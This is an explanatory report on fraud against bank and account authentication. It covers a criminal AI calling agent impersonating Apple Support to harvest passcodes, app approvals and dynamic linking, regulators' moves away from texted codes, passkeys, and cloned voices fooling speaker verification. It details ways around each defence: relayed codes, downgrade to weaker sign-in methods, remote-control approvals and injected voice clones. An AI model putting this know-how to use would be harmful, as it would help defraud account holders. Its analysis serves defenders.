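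Partly because of Work Panel's visual design, Diallo thinks it likely that someone built it with substantial help from AI coding tools. That would make the criminals' software cheaper to produce, but it doesn't mean that employees were talking to a machine.

The thieves who robbed Tony apparently first contacted him through Google Assistant, an automated service that can hold a two-way conversation. AnonyMousKIT is a much better documented case, because its operators exposed their own records.

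#### AnonyMousKIT's 200 calls

Apple's Activation Lock ties a phone to its owner's Apple account, so a thief can't easily resell the phone without the owner's login. AnonyMousKIT is a paid service that tries to get that login. Thieves enter the owner's details once, and the service can then contact the owner by email, text, WhatsApp, recorded call or a call from an AI agent. SOCRadar's *Exposing AnonyMousKIT*, published in August 2026, analysed the service's source code, its logs and records of 200 AI calls.

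The agent introduced itself as Alice from Apple Support. It asked for the phone's passcode, then directed the owner to a link sent by text. The linked page prompted for the passcode, the Apple account login and finally a live six-digit code. The agent named the correct phone model, and the page showed the phone's reported location on a map, which must have been convincing to someone hoping to get the phone back. Apple says it never asks for a password, passcode or two-factor code to provide support.

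The 200 calls cost $19.24 in AI fees, or about 9.6 cents each:

| Outcome | Calls |
|---|---|
| The victim hung up | 100 |
| The call ended after a silence | 48 |
| Nobody answered | 24 |
| Platform error or busy line | 28 |

Nobody has published a count of captured codes. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners* (2026) notes that SOCRadar gives no number of passcodes, logins or two-factor codes for any of the five channels. The number can't be worked out from call outcomes either, because someone who hung up may have refused at once or given away the passcode first.

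At least one victim gave away the passcode. In a transcript that SOCRadar published, the agent asks for it, repeats the digits and gets a "yes". If that was the only success, the AI fees came to $19.24 for one passcode, far less than the price of a recent iPhone. But the published exchange ends when the agent tells the victim to open the link, so it doesn't show the victim giving up a one-time code. The agent was also instructed to hang up once the victim had finished, and none of the four recorded outcomes describes a call that ended that way. Perhaps few victims got that far on the phone, or perhaps completed calls were recorded under another heading.

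#### What AI changes

Cost is the clearest change, but AI agents' advantage over human callers is smaller than the 9.6 cents alone would imply, because the operators Diallo describes pay callers per capture and so don't pay wages for failed calls either. With an AI agent, they also don't have to recruit callers, supervise them or stop them from stealing the results.

Thieves can now also target people whose language they don't speak. AnonyMousKIT's developers made English, Spanish and Portuguese versions of the same persona, and 179 of the 200 calls went to Brazil.

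In the published transcript, the agent also waits through silences of 10 and 24 seconds, and when it mishears part of the passcode, it politely asks for the rest. The longest call lasted 20 minutes, but the median was only 22 seconds.

Large-scale automated calling is still mostly a possibility. Software can make many calls at once, but these 200 were spread over nine months, fewer than one a day. The last recorded call was on 30 May 2026, though the service's emails continued until the end of July. AnonyMousKIT's customers may have found the calls disappointing, or its operators may have moved the calls to an account that SOCRadar didn't find.

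The agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Transcription errors disrupted at least one call. Newer systems would probably handle the conversation better. They wouldn't need to imitate anyone the victim knows, since few people would recognize a particular Apple employee's voice.

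## Approvals in a banking app and codes tied to a payment

Instead of sending a code, a bank can ask the customer to accept or refuse a sign-in or payment in an app on their phone. This avoids several weaknesses of text messages, but an impostor can still persuade the customer to accept.

### How an app approval works

Banks differ in the details, but a typical design has four steps:

1. **Enrolment.** Nadia installs the app and proves who she is. The app creates two linked keys, keeps the private one in protected storage on her phone and sends the public one to the bank.
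2. **Request.** When someone tries to sign in or pay from her account, the bank creates a random number called a *challenge*. It sends this to the app over an encrypted internet connection, with a description of what it wants her to approve.
3. **Unlocking.** Nadia reads the request and unlocks the private key with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. **Signed answer.** If she accepts, the app signs the challenge and her answer with the private key. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It accepts each challenge only once, so a recorded answer is useless later.

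One approval can therefore supply two factors: the phone, and the fingerprint or PIN that unlocks the key. NIST counts an approval as multi-factor only if the app requires the fingerprint or PIN every time. If the app stays unlocked between approvals, an approval proves only that somebody has the phone.

Compared with a texted code, an app approval changes the impostor's options as follows:

| Attack on a texted code | What happens with an app approval |
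|---|---|
| SIM swap or number porting | It fails, because the key stays on the old phone, unless the bank lets someone enrol a new phone with a texted code |
| Interception in the phone network | It fails, because the request doesn't travel as a text and reading it wouldn't reveal the key |
| Malware on the phone | It can still succeed if the malware can operate the banking app |
| Relay through a fake page | It can still succeed if the customer approves the sign-in that the impostor has started |
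| Asking for the code in a call | The customer has no code to read out, but the caller can ask her to approve the request |

The exception in the first row is a weakness. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes victims who gave away one-time codes and then found that someone had logged in to their bank accounts from unfamiliar devices. If a texted code is enough to enrol a phone, the approvals that follow are only as secure as that code.

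### Approval fatigue and number matching

An attacker who has Nadia's password can start one sign-in after another, and each one sends a request to her phone. She may eventually accept one to make them stop or because she assumes the app is faulty, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

Repeated requests improve an attacker's chances. If Nadia had a 1% chance of accepting any one request, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 39% chance of getting in, compared with about 5% for an attacker who sent five. In practice the chance changes from one request to the next, since some people grow suspicious and others wear down, but a limit on requests clearly helps. NIST recommends that services limit how often they send requests, or how many they send after the last successful sign-in.

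Some services tried to make users pay attention by showing the same number on the sign-in page and on the phone. Users were supposed to compare the numbers before tapping a button. NIST no longer accepts this "compare and approve" method because people can tap the button without comparing the numbers, and worn-down users are especially likely to do so.

NIST requires the user to transfer a secret from one channel to the other, in either direction. Typing a texted code into a website transfers it from the phone to the sign-in page. In *number matching*, the sign-in page displays a number and the user types it into the app. Scanning a QR code with the phone also transfers the secret from the page to the phone.

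Suppose an attacker tries to sign in to Nadia's account at three in the morning. A number appears on the attacker's screen, and Nadia's app asks her to enter it. She doesn't know the number, so she can't approve the request just to get back to sleep. If the app instead gave her three numbers to choose from, a random tap would be right a third of the time. NIST rules out such lists for this reason and requires at least six random digits, so two-digit number matching doesn't meet its standard.

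Number matching doesn't stop an impostor who is on the phone with Nadia. The impostor starts a sign-in at the real bank, sees the number and reads it to her, perhaps calling it a "case number". A fake page can show her the number just as easily. This is a relay attack in which the secret travels from the attacker to the customer instead of the other way round, and NIST doesn't count any out-of-band method as phishing-resistant. Preventing this attack requires a sign-in method that checks which website the customer is using, as passkeys do.

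### Tying the approval to the amount and payee

Number matching ties an approval to a particular sign-in. A payment approval also needs to be tied to the payment itself, because malware in Nadia's browser could wait until she has signed in and then change where the money goes. The EU's payment rules address this with *dynamic linking*, which makes the code or signature depend on the amount and the payee.

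The EU's technical standards for strong customer authentication have applied since September 2019. For a remote electronic payment, they require the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and any change to either must invalidate it. The standards exempt some payments from strong authentication, including certain small payments and payments to payees already on the customer's trusted list.

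An app can meet the requirement by including the payment details in what it signs:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, amount, payee's account)

The bank then checks the signature against the payment it is about to make. If the amount or account differs from what the app signed, the check fails. A device that shares a secret key K with the bank can produce a short code instead:

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, challenge, amount, payee's account))

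The code is calculated much as in HOTP, with the payment details added to the input. An old six-digit code has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching an altered payment.

A bank can do dynamic linking without an app by texting a code that works for only one amount and payee, as long as the message names both. Husain, in *Countries phasing out SMS OTPs for online banking security*, notes that EU law restricts texted codes but doesn't ban them. Such a code is still exposed to the weaknesses of the phone network, and it protects Nadia only if she reads the amount and payee in the message.

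#### Malware changes the payee

Suppose Nadia is paying her builder 4,000 euros from a laptop infected with malware. Her phone is not infected. The builder's account number ends in 7731 and the thief's ends in 0942.

If the malware changes the account after she approves the payment, dynamic linking stops the theft automatically. Her phone signed a payment of 4,000 euros to 7731, so the signature doesn't match a payment to 0942, and the bank rejects the altered payment. An ordinary TOTP code would not stop this theft, because the malware could submit the code with the altered payment.

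If the malware changes the account before the payment reaches the bank, the signature alone doesn't prevent the theft. Nadia's laptop still shows 7731, but the bank receives 0942, the thief's account, and sends it to her phone, which displays it for approval. The theft fails if she notices the difference and refuses, but if she approves out of habit, the app produces a valid signature for the payment to the thief.

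Few people check a long account number digit by digit. A name is easier to check, but checking it only helps if the bank looks up the name from the receiving account. If the bank instead shows the name submitted with the payment, the malware can leave the builder's name in place and change only the number.

The display also has to be trustworthy. Malware that fully controls the phone might show 7731 while having the app sign 0942. This risk is greater when Nadia enters and approves the payment on the same phone, because she has no second screen outside the malware's control. NIST accepts two channels that end on the same device only if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation.

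#### The customer approves the displayed payee

Now suppose that both devices are clean, and a caller claiming to work in the bank's fraud department tells Nadia that criminals are emptying her account. The caller gives her the details of a "safe account" ending in 0942, and she enters them herself. The approval request on her phone shows a payment of 4,000 euros to 0942, which is what she expects to see.

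The customer unlocks the app with her fingerprint and approves the payment. The signature is valid, the amount and payee match, and the bank sends the money to the thief. If the app also displays an unfamiliar name, the caller can say it belongs to the employee who looks after safe accounts.

Dynamic linking worked correctly here. It gave the bank strong evidence that Nadia's enrolled phone approved this payment to this account, but the caller had lied about whose account it was. A longer code or a second fingerprint check would make no difference, because Nadia would complete those steps too.

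### Moving away from text messages

Several regulators have pushed banks to move from texted codes towards apps. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and India chose quite different rules, and their experience so far gives some idea of what the change can achieve and whom it can exclude.

#### Singapore

On 9 July 2024, Singapore's central bank and its banking association announced that major retail banks would stop using one-time codes for account logins within three months. Customers who had not activated a *digital token*, the bank's authenticator on their phone, could keep using codes, though the banks strongly encouraged them to switch. *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2024) explains that criminals had become better at tricking customers out of codes, for example with fake bank websites.

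The change covered codes generated by a digital token as well as those sent by text message. From 29 July 2024, DBS's digital-token users could no longer log in with either, according to the bank's *Making your digibank online login more resistant to phishing scams*.

Reported scams have fallen since then, from 26,563 in the first half of 2024 to 19,644 in the first half of 2025 and 16,821 in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force. Losses fell from S$522.4 million to S$410.6 million over the same two years. But the police also blocked websites and phone lines, put new duties on online platforms and intervened with victims, so these totals can't show how much the end of login codes contributed.

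The police also count "self-effected transfers", in which victims send the money themselves. These made up 78.8% of reported scams in the first half of 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* gives a share of 81.8% for the whole year, and the share was 80.8% in the first half of 2026, so it isn't rising steadily.

By those percentages, self-effected cases fell by about 12% between the two half-years, from roughly 15,500 to 13,600, while all other cases fell by about 22%, from roughly 4,200 to 3,200. Stronger authentication would produce this pattern if it made accounts harder to take over but did less to protect deceived customers. The evidence is weak, though, because the "other" group mixes different kinds of case and many defences changed at once.

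Criminals have also adapted to digital tokens. In one scheme that the police describe, they send a message claiming that a courier couldn't deliver a parcel, then use a fake website to request a small redelivery fee. Victims enter their card or banking details and authorise the transaction with their digital tokens. If the app displayed the real payment details, the victims either didn't read them or believed the criminals' explanation.

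#### United Arab Emirates

The UAE set a firm deadline. Its central bank issued a notice on 23 May 2025 and gave banks until 31 March 2026 to comply with most of it. OneSpan's *UAE's Central Bank boosts consumer protection against rising fraud* (2025), a summary by a company that sells authentication products, describes two separate restrictions:

- For financial transactions and account set-up, banks may not rely on a texted code, an emailed code or a fixed password as the *only* method.
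- For 3-D Secure, the system that banks use to check online card payments, they may not use any of these even as a second factor.

News reports often described this as a complete ban. Al Amir reported in *New rule* that banks would begin phasing out texted and emailed codes on 25 July 2025. The day before, the central bank told The National (2025) that it hadn't issued a notice specifically about cancelling them. Both accounts can be true if the May notice, which covers fraud controls in general, led banks to drop the codes.

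The notice also addresses problems that a signature can't solve. Banks must show the payee's name, account number, bank and account type before a customer confirms a domestic transfer. For instant payments, customers must be able to check whether the name matches the account number. A first login from a new device requires strong identity checks such as face recognition, so a texted code alone is no longer enough to enroll a phone.

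Banking apps must also detect screen sharing, malware and active phone calls, and suspend the session if they find any. That could interrupt the caller who is guiding Nadia to a "safe account". It would not help if the caller rang her landline. It would also stop her from paying the real builder while discussing the bill with him on her mobile.

Shortly before the deadline, Emirates NBD said it had moved more than 2.5 million digitally active card customers to in-app approval, according to Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026). Commercial Bank of Dubai said it had moved all its 3-D Secure payments to a "secure code" in its app, for which more than 80% of active users had registered. The remaining users, possibly almost a fifth, presumably either made no such payments or couldn't complete them. If customers have to type the code into a web page, an impostor can still relay it.

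Access problems became visible in October. Al-Minshawi (2026) reported in *UAE banks drop SMS OTPs and switch to biometric verification* that banks had suspended app access for customers who hadn't completed face and iris checks. A week later, Al-Minshawi (2026) described in *متعاملون* ("Customers") people who had tried to complete the checks but got a message that the service was unavailable. Call centres told some of them to wait three days to a week for an answer to their complaint. Some temporarily couldn't make transfers or pay bills, and customers asked for another way to verify themselves when the app fails.

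These reports show that lockouts happened but not how common they were, because they don't count the people affected. There is even less evidence on fraud. *UAE Central Bank tightens fraud controls* (Al-Minshawi, 2026) summarises a central bank report that describes stricter rules and a new anti-fraud centre, but gives no fraud totals. It remains unclear whether the change reduced losses.

Hong Kong's banking regulator takes a less abrupt approach. It allows texted codes for customers who have a legitimate need for them, such as those without the banking app, and for those who explicitly choose them (HKMA, 2025). Banks should then manage the extra risk, for instance by delaying a large transfer to give the customer time to notice and report fraud. This keeps people from losing access, but it slows payments and leaves customers exposed to stolen codes.

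#### India

India's directions, in force since 1 April 2026, still list a texted code as an acceptable factor, and the Reserve Bank of India lets banks offer customers a choice of factors. So the April deadline probably changed less for ordinary customers than the UAE's did.

The requirement that one factor produce proof unique to the transaction is weaker than dynamic linking. A random code that the bank sends for one payment and accepts only once can satisfy the requirement. The directions don't require the code to depend on the amount and payee, or the bank to show both to the customer. A bank could add these protections, but one that met only the minimum might accept a genuine code for a payment that malware had altered.

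The directions also let banks compare a payment with the customer's usual location, device and behaviour, and ask for more evidence if the payment looks risky. Banks had until 1 October 2026 to introduce a way to validate one-off online card purchases from foreign merchants when the merchant's side requests authentication.

Less than eight months after the April deadline, the Reserve Bank proposed further safeguards. MK's *RBI draft* reports that, from July 2027, banks would have to offer a one-tap "Stop Switch", spending limits set by the customer and a check by a trusted person. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) adds that the regulator has reportedly dropped an earlier plan for a mandatory one-hour cooling period. However, Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) lists delayed credit and restrictions on incoming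 funds among the measures still under consideration.

The proposals address cases where the customer passes every authentication check and still sends money to a criminal. The Stop Switch would help Nadia only once she suspected something. A trusted person might object while she still believed the caller, if that person saw the payment details and hadn't been deceived by the caller as well.

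## Passkeys and other sign-in methods that resist phishing

A fake site can pass on a typed code because the code works for whoever submits it. A *passkey* uses a cryptographic key pair instead of a typed password. The key pair belongs to one website or app and signs a fresh challenge. The signed data include the address of the page that asked for the signature, so a signature made for a fake page does not work on the real one.

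Passkeys on the web follow the WebAuthn (Web Authentication) standard. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, published the first version in March 2019 and the current one, Level 3, on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

### Registration and sign-in

Suppose Nadia's bank owns the domain harbourbank.example and its sign-in page is at login.harbourbank.example. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out how she would register a passkey:

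1. Nadia signs in by whatever method the bank already accepts. The bank's server sends her browser a random challenge, a label for her account, a list of signature algorithms it accepts and a *site identifier*, here harbourbank.example.
2. Her phone asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone does this check itself and tells the bank only whether it succeeded.
3. The phone creates a key pair for this site and this account. It keeps the private key and returns the public key.
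4. The server checks that the reply contains the challenge it sent, the web address it expects and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its site identifier. It then stores the public key with Nadia's account.

At each later sign-in, the bank sends a new challenge. The browser adds the address of the page that Nadia is on, and her phone looks for a passkey that matches the site identifier. Once she unlocks it, the phone computes

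signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data, hash of client data)

The client data contain the challenge and the page's address. The authenticator data contain the hash of the site identifier and yes-or-no flags, including one that shows whether the phone checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. The bank finds Nadia's public key, verifies the signature and confirms that the challenge and address are correct.

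Because the bank stores only public keys, an intruder who copies its files still can't sign in, whereas stolen TOTP keys would be enough.

### Why a relay fails

Suppose an impostor sends Nadia to harbourbank-login.example, which looks identical to the real sign-in page, and she believes it is real. The impostor has opened the real page, received a genuine challenge and forwarded it to her browser.

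| | Real page | Lookalike page |
|---|---|---|
| Address | login.harbourbank.example | harbourbank-login.example |
| Site identifiers it may request | login.harbourbank.example or harbourbank.example | harbourbank-login.example only |
| Matching passkey on Nadia's phone | Yes | None |
| Address in the signed data | login.harbourbank.example | harbourbank-login.example, if the phone signed at all |
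| The bank's decision | Accept | Reject |

The relay fails on Nadia's own device, because a web page can request a passkey only for its own domain or a parent of it. If the fake page requests one for its own domain, her phone has no passkey to offer. If it requests one for harbourbank.example, the browser blocks the request. Nadia has nothing to read out or type, so the impostor gets nothing to sign in with.

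Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the relay would fail at the bank. The phone would sign data containing the address harbourbank-login.example, and the bank would see that the address isn't its own. If the impostor edited the address, the signature would no longer match.

The bank's check also matters when every browser works properly. Suppose the bank once ran a competition at promo.harbourbank.example, forgot about it, and an attacker has taken over that page. Because the page is part of the bank's domain, it can request Nadia's passkey and her phone will sign. The bank will reject the signature if it compares the signed address with a short list of its own sign-in pages, but it will let the attacker in if it accepts any address ending in harbourbank.example. Level 3 gives the bank more domains to protect, because it lets one passkey cover several related ones.

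W3C's sample code for passkeys gives the user five minutes to respond, ten times as long as a TOTP step, but the extra time doesn't help an impostor.

People can also use a passkey on their phone to sign in on another computer, usually by scanning a QR code on its screen. The impostor could try to exploit this by starting a sign-in on a computer far away and showing its QR code to Nadia on a fake page. To prevent this, NIST requires the computer to pick up a wireless signal with a range of no more than 240 metres when it first connects to the phone. An impostor in another city can't complete the connection, though one in the same building might.

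### What NIST means by phishing-resistant

NIST defines phishing resistance as a protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid authenticator outputs from an impostor verifier "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. Training people to inspect web addresses therefore doesn't count, however well it works. It also doesn't matter whether the victim reached the fake site through an email, a search result or a caller's instructions.

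Only cryptographic authentication can meet the definition, and NIST recognises two ways to meet it. WebAuthn uses *verifier name binding*, which ties the response to the site's domain name. *Channel binding* ties the response to the particular encrypted connection between the user and the site. The identity cards that US government employees and military personnel insert into their computers use channel binding, signing data unique to that connection.

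The two methods differ when an attacker obtains a fraudulent certificate, the digital document that proves to browsers that a website controls its domain name. Suppose the attacker has a certificate for harbourbank.example and can also redirect Nadia's internet traffic. Her browser then treats the attacker's site as the bank's, so her phone signs data containing the bank's correct domain name, and the attacker can relay the signature. Channel binding still stops this attack, because Nadia's connection to the attacker is different from the attacker's connection to the bank. NIST considers channel binding more secure for this reason, but accepts both methods. A fraudulent certificate is much harder to get than a lookalike domain, which anyone can register.

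### Synced passkeys and keys that stay on one device

Many passkeys sync through a cloud account, so Nadia can register on her phone and sign in on her tablet. Others never leave the device that created them, such as a security key or a protected chip inside a laptop. NIST grades sign-in methods at three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3, and whether a passkey syncs determines the highest level it can reach.

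| | Synced passkey | Device-bound passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | On several devices and, in protected form, with the sync provider | In one piece of protected hardware |
| If the device is lost | Another synced device still works | The key is gone, so the user needs a spare |
| How someone else could get the key | By taking over the cloud account, or through a flaw in how it protects keys | By taking the device and unlocking it |
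| Highest NIST level | AAL2 | AAL3 |

AAL2 requires two factors. As with an app approval, a passkey supplies both only if the user unlocks it each time, which the bank can check from the flag in the signed data. AAL3 also requires phishing resistance and a private key that software cannot copy out of its hardware. A synced passkey resists phishing as well as a device-bound one, but it cannot meet AAL3 because syncing requires copying the key.

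WebAuthn also gives the bank two flags, one showing whether a passkey can sync and the other whether it already has. A bank could accept a synced passkey for checking a balance and ask for a device-bound one before a large transfer. But it has to trust the flags unless the device also supplies an *attestation*, typically a statement of the device's model, signed with a manufacturer's key. Without one, faulty or malicious software could identify itself as secure hardware.

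Synced passkeys are probably the better choice for most bank customers. Phone thefts and broken screens are common, and a customer who loses her only passkey has to go through account recovery, which an impostor can also attempt. Employers can manage spare keys more easily. In one of W3C's examples, a company mails a security key with the passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately, so a thief who intercepts the parcel can't use the key.

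### The signature algorithms after the 2026 discoveries

This protection assumes that nobody can forge a signature. W3C's sample registration accepts EdDSA and ES256, which use elliptic curves, and RS256, which uses the older RSA method. Someone who could calculate a private key from the public key could sign in as the customer without deceiving anybody.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect passkeys. They described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were chosen by NIST to withstand quantum computers.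 Both companies have brought forward the move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier attack that weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use.

Banks have reason to plan the replacement of all three algorithms, since quantum computers would eventually threaten RSA and elliptic curves anyway, but no reason here to go back to passwords or codes, which a fake page can collect today. Signatures are easier to replace in time than encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them after a later breakthrough, but an old sign-in signature is useless because its challenge has expired.

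The change would still take considerable work. An existing passkey can't switch algorithms, so customers would have to register new ones. *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) adds that attestation, certificates and the secure channels between devices would also have to change, and that the limits of existing hardware make this harder.

### How many people use passkeys, and how well they work

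The best figures on passkey use come from services that can count their own sign-ins. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) combines data from nine of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. The alliance is an industry association that promotes passkeys, so it has an interest in good results, but not all of the results are favorable. On average, 93% of accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one.

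The same index found that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. The FIDO Alliance calls this a 30% higher success rate, but the gap is 30 percentage points. The services also reported 81% fewer help-desk incidents related to signing in. Some of the difference may arise because people with newer phones and more confidence are more likely to set up passkeys. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because users can't mistype a passkey and don't have to wait for one to arrive.

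Surveys give higher figures for adoption. In May 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Of the 11,000 consumers it surveyed in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but only 49% used passkeys regularly when they could. The 75% includes people with a passkey on only one account, so most sign-ins could still use other methods. Dashlane (2026), which makes a password manager, found that passkeys accounted for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. Its data come from its own customers, but they agree fairly well with the 26% in the index. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports from the same data that passkey sign-ins had doubled.

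FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations are deploying passkeys for employees, while a June survey in Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* found that only 13% had deployed them at scale. The 68% includes pilots, which may involve only 20 people. A survey by Okta and the security-key maker Yubico, which Pogorelec (2026) covered in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, found that even among security professionals, 87% of whom knew about passkeys, 43% still logged in to work with a password.

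Public services may increase passkey use faster than banks do. The UK government is introducing passkeys for the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login, its shared sign-in for public services (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

None of these figures measures account takeover, which is what a bank most needs to know. A third of the consumers in the 2026 survey had experienced a compromised account or received a breach notification, but that figure mixes accounts with and without passkeys, and a notification may concern a leak that no sign-in method could have prevented. The case that passkeys reduce takeovers therefore rests mainly on how they work. Criminals' behaviour provides some support, since the phishing software used by O-UNC-053, the group that phones company employees, isn't designed to get past passkeys. A service could test the effect by switching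 off codes for a random group of passkey users and comparing their rate of takeovers with that of the remaining passkey users. Comparing customers who chose passkeys with those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group is probably more careful already.

### Ways around a passkey

The easiest way to get past a passkey is to use a weaker sign-in method that the account still accepts. If Nadia's bank still accepts her password and a texted code, a fake page can leave out the passkey option and ask for those instead. The impostor can then use them to sign in, even though she has a passkey. The Hacker News reported that O-UNC-053's callers rely on such weaker methods.

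In the index, 36% of accounts had a passkey. If customers with passkeys signed in as often as the others, they used passkeys for about 72% of their sign-ins and other methods for the remaining 28%. If they signed in more often than average, the passkey share would be lower. Many of these customers are therefore used to being asked for a code, so a fake page that asks for one doesn't look strange.

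An account resists phishing only if every sign-in method it accepts does. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, similarly says in Biometric Update's article that full protection requires comprehensive deployment. A bank could switch off codes once a customer has passkeys on two devices. Until then, it could treat a sign-in by code to an account with a passkey as a warning sign and hold back payments to new payees. Without codes as a fallback, more customers who lose their phones will need account recovery, so the bank has to strengthen recovery at the same time.

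A fake site that can't complete the sign-in doesn't receive a session token, but malware on Nadia's laptop can still steal her session by copying the token after she has signed in to the real site.

A passkey doesn't protect a user who approves a sign-in on a device that an attacker controls remotely. Suppose a caller claiming to be from the bank persuades Nadia to install software that lets him operate her laptop. He opens the real banking site and asks her to touch the fingerprint sensor "to confirm her identity". Because the site is genuine, her passkey works, and the bank receives a valid signature from her usual laptop and network. The caller then uses the open session. A separate security key wouldn't help if she touched it when he told her to.

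Under W3C's standard, consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the bank receives evidence only of the touch. Approving the payment on a separate phone would at least give Nadia a screen that the caller doesn't control.

A new passkey, like a newly enrolled banking app, is only as trustworthy as the sign-in that authorised it. W3C lets each website decide how users prove who they are before registering a passkey, so at some sites an impostor could add his own passkey to Nadia's account after relaying a single code. He may also persuade her to approve his device herself, perhaps by describing it as a security upgrade. The server's registration checks don't catch this, because the impostor is on the real site and answers the real challenge. They establish that the new key belongs to whoever is registering it, but not that this person is Nadia.

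The obvious defence is for the service to require an existing passkey before it adds another. That stops an impostor who has only a code, but not one who has persuaded Nadia to unlock her passkey for him. In either case, she has a chance to notice if the service warns her existing devices and imposes a delay before the new one can make payments.

### A passkey doesn't identify a caller

A passkey shows a website that the user holds a particular key. This doesn't quite identify a person, since W3C notes that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know its PIN. A passkey also can't verify who is speaking on a phone call, because the call has no web address for a browser to compare and the caller's voice carries no signature from the key. Nadia's passkey therefore doesn't show whether a man who rings her works for her bank as he claims, or whether a woman who rings the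 bank and sounds like Nadia is really her.

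## Cloned voices against voice recognition and human listeners

Good voice clones often deceive both the software and the employees that banks use to identify callers. Some banks use *speaker verification*, software that decides whether a voice matches a stored sample of the customer's voice. At others, the employee who answers has to judge whether the caller is the customer or an impostor.

### How speaker verification works

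*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of voice authentication. Developers first train a neural network on recordings of many people, so that it learns which features of speech distinguish speakers. The network turns any recording into a *vector*, a list of perhaps 200 numbers. At enrolment, the bank records Nadia several times and stores a reference vector. When someone later calls in her name, the software converts the caller's speech into a new vector and scores how similar it is to the reference.

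A common score is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score runs from −1 to 1. For a simple example, suppose each vector has only two numbers and Nadia's stored vector is (3, 4). A caller whose speech gives (4, 3) scores (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while one whose speech gives (4, −3) scores (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0. Two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

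The bank accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. Nadia's score falls when she has a cold or calls from a noisy street, and some strangers sound like her, so no threshold perfectly separates her calls from theirs. A higher threshold causes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. NIST notes that operators usually choose a threshold that keeps false acceptances low, because a genuine customer can try again or use another method.

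Researchers often summarise the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections with the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) measured a rate of about 5% for a standard speaker verifier when impostors used their natural voices, and a much higher rate when they used synthetic speech.

### How a clone produces a matching vector

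*De-AntiFake* (2025) outlines two ways to clone a voice. In *text-to-speech*, a model combines written text with a vector that describes the target's voice and predicts how the energy at each frequency should change over time. A second component, the vocoder, converts this prediction into sound. *Voice conversion* starts with someone else's speech, keeps the words and replaces the speaker's vocal qualities with the target's.

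Both methods use the target's vector to steer the output. The bank's software calculates its vectors with a different network, but both networks capture what makes a voice distinctive. Speech that closely matches Nadia's voice on one network will therefore probably score well on the other. Some current systems can imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech, and many people have posted videos in which they speak for longer than that.

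A live conversation is harder to fake than a recording. With text-to-speech, someone or something has to compose each reply before the clone can speak it. Live voice conversion changes an operator's voice as they talk, but it has to collect a short stretch of sound before converting it. A converter that works on quarter-second stretches adds at least a quarter of a second of delay, plus processing time. Longer stretches give the model more context and usually produce a better imitation, but they make the pause more noticeable. Delay hardly matters on an automated phone line that asks for a set phrase, because the impostor can prepare the clip beforehand.

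Telephone audio lowers the quality of a clone but also makes it harder to detect. A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it can't capture frequencies above 4,000 hertz. This removes detail from both the clone and Nadia's real voice, including some of the traces that could expose the clone.

The impostor can also feed synthetic speech straight into the phone line (an injection attack) instead of playing it through a loudspeaker held up to a phone (a presentation attack). Wang and colleagues assume an injection attack in their telephone scenario. The bank's own app can at least try to check that sound comes from the phone's microphone, but on an ordinary call the bank receives only the sound.

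### Joseph Cox's test at Lloyds Bank

In 2023, Vice journalist Joseph Cox tried to get into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he recorded five minutes of speech and uploaded it to a free service from ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. He called the bank's automated line and played it clips of the clone.

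When the bank's phone line asked why Cox was calling, he played a clip saying "Check my balance", according to Futurism. He typed in his date of birth, and the bank then asked him to say "my voice is my password". He played the phrase in the cloned voice and gained access to his balances and recent transactions and transfers. These details would also help an impostor pose as the bank in a later call to him.

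The date of birth and the set phrase added little protection. Relatives, colleagues and many leaked databases can supply a date of birth. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack on speaker verification to the 1990s, when researchers got past early systems by replaying a recording. A bank can defeat simple replay by asking for a different phrase on each call, but text-to-speech can produce any phrase the bank chooses.

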